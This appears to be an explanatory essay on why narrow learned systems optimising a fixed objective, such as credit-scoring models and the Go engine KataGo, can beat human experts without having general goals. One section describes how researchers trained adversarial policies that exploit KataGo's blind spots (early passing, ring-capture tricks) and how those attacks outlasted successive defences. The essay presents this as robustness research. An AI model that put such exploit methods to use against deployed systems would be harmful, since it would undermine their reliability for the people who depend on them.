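# Optimising a fixed objective: why narrow learned systems can outperform people without having general goals

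## What does it mean to train a system on a fixed objective?

Machine learning gets a computer program to do a task without anyone writing out the rules. Developers choose a type of program with adjustable numbers and a numerical measure of how well the program does, then run a procedure that changes the numbers until the measure improves. This measure is called the objective function, or objective. It is fixed in the sense that developers choose it before training begins and training never changes it.

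Much of the machine learning in commercial use applies this method to a single job. A bank's credit-scoring model estimates which applicants will fall behind on a loan, a Go engine chooses moves in a board game, and a pricing algorithm sets a seller's prices. Such systems can beat skilled people at their one task and be useless at every other. They also raise the AI safety question of whether optimising one narrow measure, hard enough or at a large enough scale, could produce a system with goals that nobody intended. The answer depends on how training works, and credit scoring is a convenient example because its simplest realistic version fits on one line.

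*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) dates quantitative credit scoring to Durand's 1941 work on instalment loans. By the 1990s the industry had settled on logistic regression, the method in the worked example below. Regulated retail lenders still rely on it, partly because a person can see what each number in the formula does.

### The table of past borrowers

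A credit-scoring model is trained on a table in which each row is a past borrower. Most columns are inputs, which are facts that were on file when the loan began, such as income or missed payments. One more column, the label, records what happened afterwards.

OpenML, a public repository of datasets, hosts a widely used table of this sort called Give Me Some Credit. It has ten inputs, including age, monthly income, number of dependents, counts of late payments by length of delay, and the share of available card and personal credit that the borrower has used. The label records whether the person went 90 days or more past due within two years. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) includes the table in a large comparison of scoring methods and reports 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom went that far past due.

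VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* gives the same 90 days and 24 months as the "performance definition" of American credit-bureau scores, the outcome a score is meant to predict. Somebody had to choose that label, and the choice discards information. A borrower who falls 80 days behind and then catches up gets the same label as one who never missed a payment, and a default on 200 counts the same as a default on 20,000.

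People also have to choose which cases go into the table. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company builds the cases behind its FICO Score. The inputs come from a consumer's credit file at one date, and the label, good payer or bad payer, comes from the same person's file 24 months later. FICO leaves out people with no repayments to observe in between, so the table mostly describes people whom some lender had already approved. Among consumers whose first file held only debt collections or adverse public records, 18.8% had enough later history to classify. FICO argues against scoring the other 81.2% based on that minority, since the few who obtained credit had probably passed extra checks on income or assets.

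### Parameters and the loss

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Take a model with two inputs: u, the share of available credit in use, and m, the number of missed payments. It first adds up a score,

z = −3 + 2u + 0.5m,

and then converts the score into a probability of default,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The second formula converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameters are −3, 2 and 0.5. A borrower with no credit in use and no missed payments has z = −3 and p of about 0.05. Each missed payment adds 0.5 to z, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65.

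Now take a borrower who uses 90% of her credit and has missed two payments. Her z is −3 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.2, and her p is 0.45. Suppose she repays.

The usual measure of how wrong a prediction like 0.45 was is the log loss. If p is the predicted probability of default, the loss is −ln(1 − p) for a borrower who repays and −ln(p) for one who defaults. This borrower repaid, so the loss is −ln(0.55), or 0.60. Had she defaulted, it would have been 0.80. A model that put every borrower at 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 each time, while one that put a good borrower at 0.99 would have a loss of 4.6 for that borrower, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Machine-learning practitioners call an objective a loss when lower is better. The objective for the whole model is the average log loss over every row in the table.

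The loss uses a logarithm because it favours accurate probabilities. Suppose that a fraction q of some group of similar borrowers will default. If the model gives them all the same probability p, its average loss on the group is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and calculus shows that this is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### One step of gradient descent

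Training adjusts the system's parameters, and for most modern systems it uses some form of gradient descent. For each parameter, this procedure calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

With log loss and this formula the slope is easy to compute. It is (p − y) times whatever the parameter multiplies, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. For the borrower above, p − y is 0.45. The constant −3 multiplies nothing, which counts as 1. The other two parameters multiply her u of 0.9 and her m of 2. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, one step gives:

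| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3 | 0.450 | −3.045 |
| Weight on u | 2 | 0.405 | 1.959 |
| Weight on m | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.410 |

After the update, the formula gives her z = −0.46 and p ≈ 0.39, and the loss has fallen from 0.60 to 0.49. The weight on missed payments changed most because m was her largest input.

The adjustment changes other borrowers' scores too. A borrower with 30% of credit in use and a clean record goes from 8.3% to 7.9%, although nothing about that person has changed. One repayment should not have so much influence, and in practice the procedure averages slopes over many borrowers before it adjusts the parameters. If 100 people exactly like the first borrower each have a score of 45%, and 45 of them default, the 55 who repay each pull the score down with strength 0.45, while the 45 who default each pull it up with strength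 0.55. Both sides total 24.75, so the parameters don't change. Training settles when these pulls balance across all the borrowers in the table.

The loss surface for logistic regression is shaped like a bowl, so it does not matter where the parameters start. A neural network chains together many layers of such sums and squeezes and may have billions of parameters. It learns by the same procedure, but its loss surface is far more rugged, so two training runs with different starting values can end with different parameters and about the same loss.

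### Unseen borrowers, and what trees add

A low loss on past cases does not by itself show that a model will predict new ones well. A model with enough parameters could memorise the table, giving each past defaulter a p near 1, and still predict very poorly for new applicants. Developers therefore hold some rows back, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-back rows.

Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression averaged 0.715, while CatBoost, a program for building boosted decision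 trees, reached 0.750.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is u above 0.8? is m above 1?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and adds up their numbers to get z. Each new tree is fitted to the error left by the earlier ones, which with log loss is the same p − y used in the gradient step above. Unlike the one-line formula, the trees can represent effects that are nonlinear or that depend on other variables. A missed payment adds 0.5 to z for everyone in the formula, but a set of trees can add almost nothing for a borrower with plenty of unused credit and a great deal for one close to the limit, if that is the pattern in the table.

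The gain from boosting is smaller than its reputation might suggest, at least on tables like these. XGBoost, another boosting program, averaged only 0.725 in the same comparison. When Baesens and colleagues compared the best method from each family, one of their rank tests found no significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression over 14 datasets. Better inputs can also close the gap. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) gave a logistic model a fuller description of each borrower's credit history over time, and the model matched XGBoost, including on loans from a later period.

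### From a probability to a loan

The model only produces a number between 0 and 1. The lender has to use that number to decide whether to make a loan, and this requires facts that appear nowhere in training.

Suppose a lender earns 12 on a loan of 100 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is 12(1 − p) − 60p, or 12 − 72p, which is positive when p is below 1/6. The lender should therefore approve applicants whose probability of default is below about 16.7% and refuse the rest. At 45%, the borrower from the example would cost the lender an average of 20.4. The lender should still refuse at 39%, the estimate after the gradient step. For applicants with no missed payments, this rule means approving anyone who uses less than about 70% of their credit. With two missed payments, the limit drops to just under 20%.

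The figures 12 and 60 come from the lender's business, not from the model. If the lender raised its interest rate so that a repaid loan earned 20, the cut-off would move to 1/4 and thousands of decisions might change, but the model's parameters would stay the same. The log loss has no term for profit. It applies the same formula to an error for an applicant with a default risk near 17%, where the error could change the decision, and to an error for one near 60%, whom the lender would refuse anyway.

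The benchmark results show that a model can rank borrowers well without estimating their probabilities of default accurately enough for lending decisions. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, had the best AUC in the study by Baesens and colleagues, at 0.764. Yet it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost tended to overestimate it, by 1.27 points, and logistic regression was off by 0.08. AUC does not measure these errors because it depends only on how borrowers are ranked, but a lender applying a cut-off of 1/6 to probabilities that are too low will approve people it should refuse. *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper on loans from a large online lender, similarly reports that machine-learning methods beat the logistic model more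 clearly at ranking loans than at estimating probabilities.

Lenders can correct for this by recalibrating, which means fitting a second, simpler formula that maps the model's outputs onto observed default rates. They can also change the objective. Baesens and colleagues cite several studies that train credit models directly on cost or profit. Training would then use the 12 and the 60, which it ordinarily does not.

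### When the borrowers change

Holding back a random fifth of the table tests the model on applicants it has not seen, but they come from the same years as the applicants it trained on. In use, the model will score people who apply later, so a stricter test splits the data by date. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) does this by training each year's model on all earlier years and testing it on the year that follows them.

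Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) define it for lending as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and distinguish several ways it can happen. The mix of applicants may change, for example because more people with high balances apply (covariate shift). The overall share of defaulters may change (label shift). The relationship between inputs and outcomes may also change, so that a person with a given u and m is now more likely to default than before (concept shift).

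The last of these most directly undermines the worked example. An applicant with half her credit in use and no missed payments has a z of −2 and a p of 0.12, so the lender approves the loan and expects to make about 3.4 on it. If a recession then doubles everyone's odds of default, her true probability rises to 0.21, which is above the cut-off, and the lender loses an average of 3.3 on each such loan. The model still returns 0.12 because its parameters come from the old table and nothing in the formula responds to a recession.

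This happens with real loans, and the effect can be worse for more flexible models. In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, machine-learning methods improved default predictions a good deal for unseen loans made around the same time as the training loans, but much less for loans made in later months. For loans made late enough, the traditional logistic model did better. This is probably because methods that can pick up finer patterns also pick up ones that do not last.

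The standard remedy is to train the model again. Rahman and Tabassum used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to compare a model frozen before 2010 with one retrained every year on the latest three years, one recalibrated every year, and one updated only when a drift measure crossed a threshold. Selective updating performed more steadily than yearly retraining and cost about 73% less, with a modest loss in ranking accuracy. The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating, so it would differ for a lender with different overheads. In every version, the correction comes from outside the trained model, when a person, or a monitoring program that a person set up, detects that conditions have changed and starts the training process again.

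### Learning from rewards

A credit model learns from labels, which is called supervised learning. A Go engine or a pricing algorithm usually has no labels to learn from, because nobody knows the best move or the best price. Reinforcement learning handles such cases. The system takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on the situation. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the objective as the expected discounted sum of rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are successive rewards and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. For a pricing algorithm, the reward might be each day's profit. For a Go engine, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no reward for the moves in between,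 in a game with about 10^170 positions. During training, the system tries actions, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the actions that tended to precede high reward more likely. Unlike in credit scoring, a policy's actions help determine which situations come next, so a move or a price chosen today can affect rewards much later.

### Narrow and general

The credit model, the Go engine and the pricing algorithm are narrow systems because their inputs, outputs and competence are limited to one task or a few related ones. A general model is competent across many unrelated tasks. Large language models are the familiar example. After training on enormous amounts of text, they can translate, write computer code and answer questions about law.

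The difference is one of degree. The two-input formula is extremely narrow. A CatBoost model with thousands of trees is far bigger but just as narrow, since it still takes in a borrower's row and returns one probability. TabPFN-3 is less narrow. Baesens and colleagues applied it, with its parameters unchanged, to all 14 loan-default datasets and to a different problem, predicting how much of a defaulted loan the lender would fail to recover. It needed only a set of labelled past cases with each new question, though it can take only tables as input.

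Systems also don't fall on a single scale from narrow to general. Russell points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the range of tasks a system can handle from its ability to take on a new one without people redesigning or retuning it. This distinction is useful even to readers who doubt the rest of his scheme. A system's size, range of tasks and freedom to act can each grow without the others, so anyone making an argument about what "scaling up" does to a system needs to specify which of them is growing.

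### Russell's standard model

All the systems above follow a pattern that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model of AI. In this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its choices serve the objectives it has been given. Russell summarises it as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." The pattern predates AI and also appears in other fields, where statisticians minimise expected loss, control engineers minimise a cost function, and economists maximise utility.

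Russell objects to the first half of that summary. In Go, the only aim is to win, and a programmer can write that down exactly. Outside such artificial settings, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. The lender in the credit example presumably wants profit over many years, compliance with discrimination law and customers who come back, but has written down none of this. The log loss on a 90-day label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lender wants, and proxies tend to diverge from the real aim when optimised hard (Goodhart's law). Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and so have reason to defer to people.

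He holds that a capable enough system pursuing a fixed objective that people gave it would be enough to cause disaster, even if the system never developed aims of its own. This differs from the claim about goals nobody intended, and evidence for his claim is not automatically evidence for that one.

"The machine does the rest" is also ambiguous, because "the machine" could mean the program in use or the process that trained it. For a route-finding program, one of Russell's examples, it is the program in use, which stores a number for each stretch of road and searches for the route with the lowest total. The credit model does no such search. Its training process optimises the objective, using the loss, the labels and the learning rate. The trained model that the lender then uses consists of three numbers and a formula for combining them with u and m. The loss is not part of that formula. If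 the lender deleted the training program and the table of past borrowers, every applicant would still get the same score.

Different models can fit the same objective equally well. Suppose the table had a third input, c, the number of calls from the bank's collections desk, and the desk had always made exactly one call per missed payment. A model with 0.5m in its formula and a model with 0.5c in its place would then give identical probabilities for every past borrower, in both the training rows and the held-back ones, and so have the same loss. Now suppose the bank closes the desk next year, so c is zero for everyone. For an applicant with half her credit in use and two missed payments, the first model gives a probability of 0.27 and she is refused, while the second gives 0.12 and she gets the loan. The lender could not have learned which model it had by studying the loss function. It would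 have had to examine the trained model or test it on cases where m and c differ. Whether a trained model has a goal is a harder question, but answering it also requires examining or testing the model.

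## Why can a narrow system beat human experts?

Simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts who see the same file, even though an experienced loan officer knows a great deal about borrowers that the three-parameter formula leaves out. This is partly because a formula is consistent and can weigh many factors at once. Training can also give some systems far more feedback than a person gets in a career, and a game engine can search thousands of continuations before it chooses a move.

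### Consistency

A formula gives the same loan application the same score every time, but a loan officer who sees it twice, a few months apart, may well reach two different answers. Fatigue, mood and the quality of the previous applicant can all sway her decision, though none of them affects whether this borrower will repay.

It is easy to calculate what this inconsistency costs. Let S be the officer's sound judgement of risk, meaning what she would conclude if nothing irrelevant affected her. Suppose that S has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship.) Her actual judgement is S + N, where N is random noise unrelated to S or to the outcome. The noise spreads her judgements out without making them any more informative, so the correlation falls to

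0.6 × √(Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N))).

If the noise has the same variance as S, the fraction is 1/2 and her correlation falls to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. A mediocre formula with a correlation of 0.5 would then beat her, even though her judgement without the noise would have a correlation of 0.6. Judging each file four times independently and averaging the results would raise her correlation to about 0.54, but few lenders would pay for the repeated reviews.

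Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 such studies, covering many kinds of prediction, and concluded that the formula almost always matched or beat the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were only about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

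The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in the 1970s that the formula does not even need good weights. One of his "improper" linear models puts every input on the same scale and adds them up with equal weights. A person uses common sense only to decide whether each input counts for or against. Models this crude often predicted better than experts. Dawes also reported that a linear model fitted to experts' past judgements could predict outcomes better than the experts. Such a model applies the experts' usual weights without the noise in their judgements. Its advantage probably comes from this consistency, because it has no information about outcomes that the experts lacked.

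### Weighing many factors

A formula can also use more information than a person can. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, measured this at a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned borrowers to loan officers at random and recorded every coded fact the officers saw. It charged all borrowers about the same interest rate, so officers mainly decided how much to lend.

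Liu trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict repayment. Liu then used loans held back from training to test a rule that gave larger loans to borrowers the model rated as safer, and estimated that the rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

To find out what the officers were missing, Liu fitted a model for each officer to predict that officer's decisions. The repayment model's predictions depended on 147 variables, while the officers' decisions depended on only 25 to 56. A weighted sum of those variables accounted for close to 90% of the variation in the officers' decisions, so the officers were in effect using short linear formulas. A weighted sum of the 147 variables accounted for only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. Liu takes this as a sign that the model had found nonlinear patterns that the officers ignored.

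The officers also gave too much weight to striking facts. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had a large negative entry somewhere in their accounts, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. If one borrower in ten defaults, then by Bayes' rule the risk for a borrower with such an entry is about 16.5%. That is higher than average, but about five in six of these borrowers will still repay. Officers approved smaller loans for them than the model's estimates justified.

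The 38% figure comes from recalculating past loans, and Liu could not observe how borrowers would have handled the larger loans. An experiment that uses a formula to make real loans is stronger evidence.

### A randomised experiment in car lending

In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised comparison of human and automated underwriting. In 2013 a large American auto lender introduced a program that decides whether to lend and on what terms. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the program or a person, with even odds. Jansen and colleagues count about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

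Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4% on the amount invested. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a gain of 10.2%. They were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. Some of the extra profit came from interest, which was about 0.44 points higher on the program's loans. About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so part of the profit is an estimate. The gain was similar (2.5 points) among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

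The program behind these results was a simple equation. Jansen and colleagues write in their appendix that its coefficients came from a regression that estimated the risk of default, so it was learned in the same sense as the one-line credit formula. They also used a neural network, combined with two other models, but only to estimate how unfinished loans would turn out.

The human underwriters followed written guidelines that sorted applications into risk tiers and set one interest rate for each tier, so borrowers at opposite ends of a tier were quoted the same rate despite their different risks. Some of the program's advantage may therefore come from the lender's coarse tiers, which underwriters with more freedom might have improved on.

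People and the program performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The program did better on riskier loans and on complex ones, which the researchers define as loans whose outcomes are hard to predict from past data. It earned 4.1 points more profit than people did on the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points more on the quarter with the highest. We would expect this if people struggle to combine many factors, since there is little to weigh up when a borrower has a spotless record.

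Staff incentives are another explanation. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate for loans above 125% of the car's value. It also competed with other lenders in an auction for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win could offer a risky borrower a cheap loan just under the limit. Among loans just below 125%, the program's loans had a default rate 8 points lower than the human underwriters' loans after three years, and its lead in profit grew to 7.5 points.

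Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Complex loans might be easier to manipulate, and if so, the gap on those loans would be further evidence of poor incentives. Indarte suggests checking whether the human underwriters beat the program at maximising their own pay. If they did, they were skilled but working towards a different objective from the lender's. Indarte also asks for data on rejected applicants to help confirm that the assignment was random.

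The experiment is good evidence that a fitted equation can outperform professional underwriters working under ordinary guidelines and pay. It is weaker evidence of how much of the gap comes from limits on human judgement.

### What loan officers add

An equation can use only the facts that someone has coded for it, while a loan officer can phone the borrower, ask why sales dropped in March and judge the answer. Economists call what the officer learns this way soft information. In a summary of his 2014 paper *Why Hire Loan Officers?*, Wang estimates its value with data on about 32,000 borrowers from a Chinese lender. The lender's officers saw a credit score, financial statements, references, notes and photographs. Wang compared their profits with those of an algorithm that used only coded facts, more than 700 per borrower.

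The average officer added just over $35 of profit per loan compared with the algorithm and cost about $11 in pay, but some officers did worse than the algorithm. Wang had calibrated the algorithm on how the same borrowers actually repaid, an advantage no lender would have in practice.

Wang's and Liu's findings seem to conflict because the two studies made different comparisons. Liu's officers had no algorithmic rating, and a model using the same coded facts did much better than they did. Wang's officers already had a credit score, and he measured what they added to it. Liu also found that officers contributed something of their own, since the part of their decisions that the coded facts could not explain strongly predicted repayment. Striking entries in the accounts distorted the officers' reading of the file, but also led them to ask useful questions and gather more soft information.

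Together, the studies suggest that people are better at finding information than at combining it. Liu cites a randomised experiment by Costello and colleagues in which lenders got better results when people could add private information to a machine-generated score. A lender therefore has reason to rely on officers to collect facts and on a formula to weigh them, at least while the formula's data remain relevant.

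### The pandemic

Consistency becomes a disadvantage when conditions change, as in the earlier recession example. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the lenders had not randomly chosen which applications to automate, Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies abruptly automated more of their decisions.

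Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed about equally well for these borrowers, most of whom had fairly good credit. Khoei estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within 36 months. That number is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of all the loans near the thresholds defaulted in that time. Crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, by more than ten.

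Khoei's second comparison gives a more believable figure. At lenders that fully automated their underwriting, 36-month default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that also used people. The two kinds of lender differ in other ways that might matter in a pandemic, but both comparisons point in the same direction.

After the pandemic began, human underwriters made smaller loans over shorter periods relative to the automated systems. Khoei argues that they recognised that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in some industries. This is plausible, although the data record the loans but not the underwriters' reasons. Defaults at fully automated lenders rose most among people with low incomes and low credit scores. In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, which took place in calmer years, the equation's lead was also largest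 for borrowers with low scores.

Over a longer period the gap at Nissan and Volkswagen narrowed again, probably because the lenders had updated their systems with new repayment data. Until such data exist, a person has an advantage over a formula because the person can also use information from the news.

### More feedback than a career can supply

Loan officers also improve with practice, but slowly. Liu's lender had about 40 officers and approved about 14,000 loans a year, or about 350 per officer. At that rate an officer would need more than 400 years to see as many outcomes as the Give Me Some Credit table contains. Most of the loans also ran for 12 to 24 months, so by the time an officer learned that a borrower had defaulted, she might not remember why she had approved the loan. A training process compares each prediction with its outcome immediately, and can go through the whole table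 as many times as the developers choose.

Credit data still accumulate only as fast as people borrow and repay. Games do not have this limit, because a program can generate its own experience by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, without using human games.

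*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how a later program, KataGo, uses the same method. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from that position. KataGo plays complete games against itself, using a search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the moves the search preferred and the value head towards the actual result of the game.

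The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network improves by imitating it. The improved network then makes the next search better. Every game provides many training examples that no person has to label, and the opponent is always exactly as strong as the program. A professional who played one serious game a day for 30 years would finish about 11,000 games, while programs like AlphaZero play millions.

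### Fast search

The search in AlphaZero and KataGo is called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one position at a time. Each pass down the tree is a visit. At every branch the search has to decide which move to explore further, and a simplified form of the rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimated chance of winning in the continuations explored so far, and P is the policy head's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits in which the search chose this move, and the constant c controls how much the search explores.

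Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. The policy head gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. A has received 80 visits, with an average value of 0.52, and B has received 20, with an average of 0.60. The rule gives A a score of 0.52 + 0.8 × 10/81, or 0.62, and gives B a score of 0.60 + 0.2 × 10/21, or 0.70. The next visit therefore goes to B. If B's average value stays higher, B will collect most of the later visits and the program will play it, although the network initially gave A the higher probability. Training on that result raises the network's probability for B in similar positions.

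Search adds a great deal of strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network at the time of their experiments played like a top-100 European player without any search. With 4,096 visits per move it was already much stronger than the best human players. (A network may also learn to look ahead internally, but this search is a separate program that developers wrote by hand.)

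*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go programs as far beyond human ability in average play, and puts the superhuman threshold for a later KataGo network at 64 visits. Self-play engines are also among the top chess programs, and one of them, Leela Chess Zero, won a major engine tournament in 2023.

A credit model's advantages over people are its consistency, its weighting of the evidence and the amount of data behind it. It doesn't search as a Go engine does, which is one reason its lead over people is much smaller than the engine's.

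### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether a program as strong as KataGo still had weaknesses an opponent could exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any player. Its developers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters.

In ordinary self-play both sides learn, but here KataGo's network stayed frozen and training used only the adversary's moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate improved.

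The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It led KataGo into positions where it passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

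Repeating the attack against the repaired KataGo produced a different adversary. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate collapses only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Even at 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

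The adversary is a terrible Go player. Human amateurs beat it easily, so its wins over KataGo do not come from greater general skill.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself, without computer help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

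### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, each of nine rounds trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network, to find out whether the type of network was responsible for the weakness. They then trained new attacks against each defended program.

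| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
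| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. Every defence worked well against the specific attack it was designed for, but none withstood an attacker that could keep training. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in size and shape that a human player would barely notice.

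Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. A program whose opponent is identical in strength and style has little reason to explore strange positions, so both sides can keep making the same mistake without either exploiting it. Other training methods, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, might do better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

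A rare weakness barely affects a program's average error over the positions it normally meets. Suppose that one position in 10,000 contains a dangerous ring and that the network misjudges every one of them. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to its overall error rate, so fixing the problem would barely reduce the average error that training is meant to reduce. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer almost every game towards it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though, because KataGo kept making these mistakes after its developers added many examples to its training.

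A system can outperform people on average and still have gaps that a beginner would not have. Novices at Go can learn to defend a ring of stones after a short explanation, while the Go program KataGo, even with enough search to play at a superhuman level, keeps losing to new variations of the attack. A credit model with an excellent AUC could also be badly wrong about a rare type of borrower, and the AUC would not show it.

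None of the mechanisms that make these systems strong requires goals beyond the task. The car lender's equation only combines the risk factors in a loan file. KataGo's search comes closer to pursuing a goal, since it compares moves by their expected effect on the result. But it can choose only legal moves, and it scores only the outcome of the game. Raising the search from 64 visits to 10 million lets it compare more Go positions but doesn't give it any new objective.

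## What goes wrong when the objective is not quite what is wanted?

Users of a Go program only want it to win, but the label a lender trains a credit model to predict is a proxy for what the lender wants. The model can predict that label very well and still do harm, without having any goal of its own.

### Three rankings of the same applicants

A lender could judge a loan by whether the borrower defaults within two years, by the profit the customer brings in over a lifetime, or by whether the loan leaves the borrower better off. These measures can rank the same applicants differently, as with the three invented applicants below.

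| Applicant | Risk of default within two years | Expected lifetime profit | Effect on the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 2 | Small gain |
| Ben | 12% | 9 | Large gain |
| Cara | 6% | 14 | Loss |

Ana finds a cheaper lender after a few months and pays off the loan, so she pays little interest. Ben buys a van for his business and comes back for bigger loans. Cara goes without medicine to keep up her payments, and although she pays late fees for years, she never falls 90 days behind. A lender with money for only one loan would choose Ana to minimise the risk of default, Cara to maximise profit and Ben to benefit the borrower most. A lender relying on the model would choose Ana even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. More training would not change this, because the table of past borrowers has no column for profit or welfare.

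A safer pool of borrowers can be less profitable for real lenders too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, estimated what the loans would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. In practice, the safer borrowers often turned down the loan or shopped for better terms, which left the lender with a riskier pool but higher profits than in that estimate.

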